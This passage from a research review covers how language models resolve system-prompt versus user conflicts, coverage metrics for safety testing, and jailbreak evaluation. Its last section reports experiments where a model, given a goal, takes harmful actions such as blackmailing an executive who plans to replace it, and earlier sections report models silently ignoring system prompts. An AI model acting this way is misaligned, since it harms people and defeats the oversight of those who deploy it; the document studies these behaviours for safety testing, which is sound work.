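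Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran a broader test with 41 pairs of instructions and eight models. A program could check whether a reply followed each instruction, such as to write in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. Every model followed an instruction given alone at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

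A model might follow the user only because plain English is easier for it to process than JSON. To check for this, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. Moving an instruction into the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B. It made little difference in two models and made the other three less likely to follow the instruction, by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B.

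The activations still predicted the outcome in Llama-3.1-8B, with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their wording and which side issued each one reached 80%, because the model nearly always follows some instructions and ignores others. The activations added 17 points. Some of the early signal that Zeng found may likewise reflect the kind of instruction rather than a decision between two sources.

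### The best detector was a poor control

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system prompt, using four of the 41 conflicts. They trained one probe for each conflict, averaged the four directions and added the average at layer 12. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. At a somewhat lower strength, the share was 0.395 with the average direction and 0.11 to 0.26 with each of the four directions alone.

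The direction that separated the two outcomes best raised compliance only to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetitive text. The researchers had calculated it as

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for replies that followed the system prompt and the user, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group.

Such a direction can separate cases well and still steer poorly. For example, suppose the two groups differ by 3 in one number, which has a variance of 9 within each group, and by 0.3 in a second number, which has a variance of 0.01. Dividing each difference by its variance gives a direction of about $(0.33, 30)$, which points almost entirely along the second number. The second number separates the groups better because its gap is three standard deviations wide, while the first number's gap is only one. But if the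 decision in later layers depends on the first number, adding this direction will hardly affect the decision.

A direction that is good for reading a signal may be useless for setting it, as with the refusal directions in some newer models. The comparison did not include steering along the plain difference in means, the usual choice for refusal, so it does not show how well that method would have worked.

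Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the successful direction on one model and on the same four conflicts they had used to calculate it. They tested each conflict in two arrangements, swapping which side gave which instruction, and compliance stayed close to zero in two of the eight arrangements. In another case, the scoring program gave credit for the present tense when the steered model had switched to the future. All 41 conflicts concern form and style, so the results may not apply to safety conflicts.

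### Conflicts that users never hear about

A test that counts refusals would have detected few of the conflicts in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiments. Only 0.1–6.9% of replies to the conflicting instructions contained a refusal, depending on the model. In the rest, the model usually followed one side of the conflict and ignored the other.

Newer models can also notice a conflict and still handle it wrongly. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find where each failure began. In some failures, the reasoning never mentioned the system prompt's instruction. In others, it mentioned the instruction but prioritized the wrong side, or it reached the right decision and the reply didn't follow it. With no other conversation between the conflicting instructions, Qwen's failures on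 formatting rules came mostly from choosing the wrong side. As the researchers inserted more conversation, Qwen increasingly overlooked the system prompt. In most of Claude's failures on safety conflicts, the reasoning was correct but the reply didn't follow it.

In another test, Gemma's system prompt required English and the user asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, but in none when eight did. It still almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted.

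Models also often fail to mention such conflicts to the user. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as a helpful and a cautious assistant, or advisers to a buyer and a seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when asked whether one reply could satisfy both roles. On ordinary tasks, only 22% of replies said that the roles were incompatible, 36% mentioned some tension, and 42% did not mention the conflict.

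Asking a model directly about a conflict invites it to say there is one, which may explain part of this gap. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by including instructions that contained no conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 87% on detection, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when a normal request contained one or two conflicts, such as a request for an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten, it told the user in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 85% on detection but replied without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases.

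The replies that Lee and colleagues collected also show how models settle these conflicts. Of these replies, 45% were dominated by one role, 30% were compromises, 23% gave each role a separate part, and 2% were refusals. A language model assigned these labels and rated how far each reply leaned towards either role. It rated 35% of the apparent compromises as leaning towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

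Wording also affected the form of the reply. The model separated the two roles more often when the prompt named each one, and one role dominated more often when the prompt merged their traits into one description. These changes were about nine times as large as those from ordinary paraphrasing, so a tester who used only one wording could mistake its effect for a fixed habit of the model.

To detect such a conflict, a tester has to know what the model would have written under each instruction alone and measure which of those replies the actual one resembles. Lee and colleagues included such single-role replies for comparison. A reading at the refusal boundary cannot replace them, because it can be low whichever instruction the model followed.

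### Subtraction can remove the conflict

The method that produced the cleanest safety-critical weights in Llama-2 discarded every weight that ranked highly for both safety and utility. This is a problem for the mixed reward models, because the same step would discard the shared neurons and keep only those on the harmlessness list that are not on the helpfulness list. Removing the neurons it would keep changed accuracy on harmlessness tests by 1.2 points, compared with 10 points for removing the shared neurons. The two specialists also pushed the shared neurons in opposite directions.

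Subtracting the parts of the model that helpfulness uses also removes any place where helpfulness and safety could conflict. What remains may still be useful for testing whether a model can refuse at all, but it is a poor place to look for the reason a model refused the parent who asked about cleaning products.

None of these studies tested the weights in Llama-2 that subtraction excluded. Those weights may mostly handle ordinary language, and the model may resolve the conflict elsewhere. A tester could check this by intervening on the excluded weights during conflict cases, then doing the same to weights that matter as much to ordinary tasks but don't matter to refusal, and comparing the effects.

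Removing the shared neurons from the mixed reward models also lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 4.4 points, so the shared neurons do worse on the separation check than the neurons that subtraction would keep. In these models, the tester therefore cannot choose a part that both contains the conflict and is easy to isolate.

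## Does covering the safety directions make a test suite complete?

Covering a model's safety directions does not make a test suite complete. A high coverage score means the tests vary along the directions a researcher chose to measure. The suite may still lack requests near the line between refusing and answering, or omit some kinds of conflict entirely. Coverage is more useful for removing repetitive tests, and a method built on safety directions does this much better than older methods that count neurons.

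### From lines of code to neurons

Statement coverage reveals almost nothing about tests of a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The code is mostly the same arithmetic for every input, and what the network has learned is in its weights. They therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output $a_n(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input $x$ in the test suite $T$:

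$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{|\{n : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

To show why coverage matters, they imagined an image classifier with one neuron for noses and another for red. Few photographs activate both strongly, so ordinary tests might never reveal that the classifier mistakes a clown's face for a car. Neuron coverage would not reveal it either, because a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together.

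DeepXplore generates tests by changing an input step by step to activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input. The method found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network turned left correctly in one image but steered into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

The search looked for disagreement as well as coverage, so its success does not show that coverage finds errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by searching for errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested this more directly by generating test suites to raise neuron coverage. The suites with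 higher coverage found fewer defects, and their inputs were less natural.

### Coverage and failure in language models

Another problem with neuron coverage in language models is that it quickly approaches 100%. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) developed nine coverage criteria for these models, based on attention heads and the model's uncertainty as well as neurons. One criterion counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold at any point while the model writes its reply. In Llama-2 7B, 1,000 variations on questions from a single category of a truthfulness benchmark covered 91% of the neurons. Starting from questions in every category raised coverage only to 99.6%, so the score barely reflected how much the first suite had left out.

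Ren, Song and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to failures or only to new inputs in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One version had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as a typing error in "How". The other had a similar change that made the answer wrong. If coverage detects failures, the second set should increase it much more than the first.

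The failing inputs added 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones (the paper also gives this figure as 0.28%). One criterion counts neurons whose outputs fall outside the range seen in training. In models that generate text token by token, the noisy inputs raised this measure by 21.6 percentage points and the failing inputs by 22.1. Nearly all the increase came from adding altered text, whether or not the model failed on it.

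Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied test suites with suites made of many slight alterations of a few texts, and coverage ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion. It also ranked suites correctly by class balance in 30 of 33. When they used coverage to guide the search for new tests, the share of failing inputs rose from 15.9% to 20.5% with three criteria combined, but only to 16.0% with neuron coverage alone.

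The models had at most 7 billion weights, and the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than unsafe replies. Researchers also still dispute the newer criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. In Ren and colleagues' classification tests, adding failing inputs lowered that criterion's original score, because inputs close to existing ones can reduce the overall variation.

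### Measuring safety directions instead

Most neurons have little to do with safety, so a harmless recipe request can raise neuron coverage as easily as a harmful request. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *RACC* by measuring coverage only along directions related to harm. They are a different group from the Wei and colleagues who pruned Llama-2.

Their method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories in a safety benchmark. They record the model's activations for these prompts in four middle layers. In each layer, they subtract the average activation $\mu_0$ and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$ along which the activations vary most. A test prompt $x$ with activation $h(x)$ then gets a score along each direction:

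$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu_0).$$

RACC turns these scores into six measures of coverage. Three treat the directions individually:

- the share of directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold;
- the share that rank among the two strongest for some prompt;
- the share of intensity bins that the prompts fill, after dividing each direction's range into ten.

The other three measures concern combinations. One is the share of direction pairs for which a single prompt scores above a threshold on both directions. For the last two, the researchers sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, then count how many clusters the tests reach and how many contain a test prompt far from the centre.

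To see how the bins work, suppose each activation has two numbers, the calibration average is $(2, 1)$, and the two directions are $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Prompt A has the activation $(5, 2)$, which differs from the average by $(3, 1)$. Its scores are $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$ on $v_1$ and $0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$ on $v_2$. Each direction has four bins: −4 to −2, −2 to 0, 0 to 2, and 2 to 4.

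| Prompt | Activation | Score on $v_1$ | Score on $v_2$ | New bins filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 2.6 (bin 4) | 1.8 (bin 3) | 2 |
| B | (1, 4) | 1.8 (bin 3) | −2.6 (bin 1) | 2 |
| C, a rewording of A | (5, 2.5) | 3.0 (bin 4) | 1.5 (bin 3) | 0 |

The three prompts fill two of the four bins on each direction, so coverage is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{4}\right) = 50\%.$$

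The rewording adds no coverage, as intended. But if the activation threshold is 1.5, prompt A alone activates both directions, and so the only pair. The same suite then has 100% coverage of both directions and pairs.

### Results against neuron coverage

Wei, Zhang and colleagues set out three design principles. Rewording a harmful prompt or adding harmless prompts should not raise coverage, and successful jailbreaks should raise it most. They tested these principles on three chat models with about 7 billion weights each by adding different kinds of prompt to a suite of direct harmful requests. The table shows the average change in coverage on two benchmarks.

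| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron criteria, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron criteria, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless requests raised the neuron criteria's scores more than other prompts did, but hardly raised RACC's score. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, drawing them from ten categories of harm instead of two raised RACC's score by 52% and the neuron score by 1%.

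This difference matters when a tester must choose prompts from a large collection. The researchers built collections in which half the prompts were rewordings or harmless requests. When they used RACC to select half of each collection, 67–70% of the selected prompts were useful on average. When they used neuron coverage, only 25–38% were useful, which is worse than picking at random.

The evidence for the third principle is weaker. The researchers repeated the test on one model, Vicuna-7B, while varying the thresholds and the numbers of bins and clusters. In their tables, jailbreaks raised the measures less than the same number of ordinary harmful requests did in 29 of the 36 fixed settings across all six measures, although the researchers write that jailbreaks consistently raised the individual measures more than other prompts did. RACC therefore works well for filtering out repetitive and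 irrelevant prompts, but it is doubtful that it can show which prompts a model will mishandle.

### Full coverage without a test near the line

Principal components calculated from harmful prompts describe how those prompts differ from one another. Subtracting the average removes what the prompts have in common, which may include what makes the model refuse them.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful a request seems and one for its topic, and the model refuses when the first is above 3. The calibration set contains the first two requests in the table.

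| Request | Harm | Topic | RACC score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 5 | −3 | −3 | Refuses |
| Help with poisoning someone | 5 | 3 | 3 | Refuses |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 2.9 | 3 | 3 | Answers |

The calibration average is $(5, 0)$. The two calibration requests differ only in topic, so the only component is $(0, 1)$. The parent's question about cleaning products gets the same score as the poisoning request, so it adds no coverage, although it is the only request near the line. The refusal directions in earlier experiments avoid this problem because researchers calculated them by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

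Real harmful prompts vary in how harmful they seem, so RACC's 64 components probably capture some of the refusal direction. A tester could measure how much by adding up the squared overlaps between the components and a refusal direction $\hat{r}$ of length one:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} (v_j \cdot \hat{r})^2.$$

The sum is 1 if the refusal direction lies entirely within the components and 0 if it lies entirely outside, as in the example. For a random direction in a stream of 4,096 numbers, the sum would average about 64/4,096, or 0.016. Wei, Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

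The researchers' own examples suggest that the components mostly follow topics. They labelled five components as deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. One of the prompts that scored highest on the sexual-content component asked for an explanation of polyamory. The prompt that added most to the coverage of pairs asked how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs. A model should answer both prompts, so a high score does not mean that the model should refuse.

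Some of the scores also reached their maximum too early. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the original suite of direct requests already activated 99–100% of the individual directions and essentially all the pairs, so adding successful jailbreaks could barely raise these two measures. A tester who stopped at full coverage would not have tried any of those jailbreaks.

Filling every bin has a similar limit. In the example with four bins per direction, four prompts could score −3, −1, 1 and 3 on both directions. They would fill all eight bins but only 4 of the 16 combinations. If the model made mistakes only when one score was high and the other low, none of the four prompts would reveal them. Objective conflicts, like the one with the holiday customer in the shop, are often combinations of this kind. RACC's measures of combinations help, but its pair measure counts only cases where both scores are high, and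 its clusters come from the calibration set. Testing every combination is impossible, since 64 directions with ten bins each have $10^{64}$ combinations.

### Conflicts missing from the calibration set

A tester who leaves a kind of harm out of both the calibration set and the tests gets no warning that it is missing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues showed how the calibration set affects the RACC score. They calculated the directions from two of OR-Bench's ten categories, then scored three suites of 100 prompts. The first suite used the same two categories, the second shared only one of them, and the third shared neither. The average score was about 10% lower for the second suite than for the first, and about 25% lower for the third.

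The researchers take this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts in its calibration set. But it also means that if a tester with a fixed number of prompts replaces harms in the calibration set with harms outside it, coverage is likely to fall, even though the suite now tests something new. A high score doesn't show that a suite tested the harms in the calibration set either, because the suite that shared no categories with it still kept about three quarters of the score.

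A tester who knows that the calibration set is missing a category can add prompts for it. In Vicuna, 20 calibration prompts were enough to largely reproduce the expected ranking of test suites, while 10 were too few. But coverage doesn't reveal which categories are missing, and the researchers acknowledge that RACC inherits any gaps in the benchmarks it relies on.

Under the second design principle, harmless requests should add no coverage, so a suite can reach maximum coverage without including any question the model should answer. Such a suite could not detect over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would pass it.

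### When the model answers safely instead of refusing

Some newer training methods make the choice between refusing and answering less important. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI described training GPT-5 with a method that grades the content of the reply instead of the decision to refuse. The method penalises replies that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations. It rewards safe replies for being helpful, including refusals that give a reason and offer a safe alternative.

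A good reply to the parent's question would list the products to keep apart and explain what to do if someone breathes in the gas, while a bad one would explain how to produce a large amount of it. Neither is a refusal, so a test that counts refusals would score them the same. RACC would too, because it scores the prompt, which is the same in both cases.

The refusal signal may still help show whether such a model is about to decline. But if the model has learned to settle the conflict by choosing which details to include, it makes much of the decision while writing the reply. A tester then has to grade the reply's content and look for internal signals that predict that content, as well as those that predict refusal.

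### Harmful actions in defence of a goal

A model can also cause harm without receiving a harmful request. In some safety tests, developers assign the model a goal that it can keep only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 252 of these conflicts, each pairing one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms.

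They first asked the model to compare goals by importance and harms by severity, without pairing any goal with a harm. From its answers they gave each goal a value $G_i$ and each harm a value $H_j$. They then presented the conflicts and measured how strongly the model preferred the harmful option, using the difference between its scores for the two possible answers. A simple formula predicted this difference:

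$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j.$$

The model favoured harm more as the goal became more important, and refusal more as the harm became more severe. The formula explained 56% of the variation on conflicts that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Harm severity alone explained 30%, and goal importance alone 23%. A test suite that covered every degree of harm but used only one goal would therefore miss much of what affects the choice. RACC's calibration set of harmful requests has no dimension intended to represent the importance of a goal assigned to the model.

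The form of the test also changed the result. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to call a tool. A tester who covered all the conflicts in ordinary chat would have underestimated how often the model acts harmfully with tools.

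The researchers then gave the model a simulated mailbox and varied how much of the conflict it had to discover for itself.

| What the model had to work out | Runs that ended in a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since the prompt stated the conflict | 45.3% |
| Which action would protect the goal | 25.4% |
| The relevant facts and the action | 2.8% |

The last figure looks reassuring, but in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Only about 13% ended in refusal. To separate these cases, Jaipersaud and Creager write the rate of harmful actions as a product:

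$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{resolved}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{resolved}).$$

In the last row, the model resolved the conflict in about 16% of runs, and about 17% of those ended in harm. Another model assigned these labels, and one of the researchers agreed with it in only 25 of 30 runs. The experiment also used a single model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different in newer ones. The distinction still applies to any test of this kind. If a more capable model found the relevant facts more often, it would face the conflict more often, and its rate of harmful actions could rise even if its preference for refusing stayed the same.
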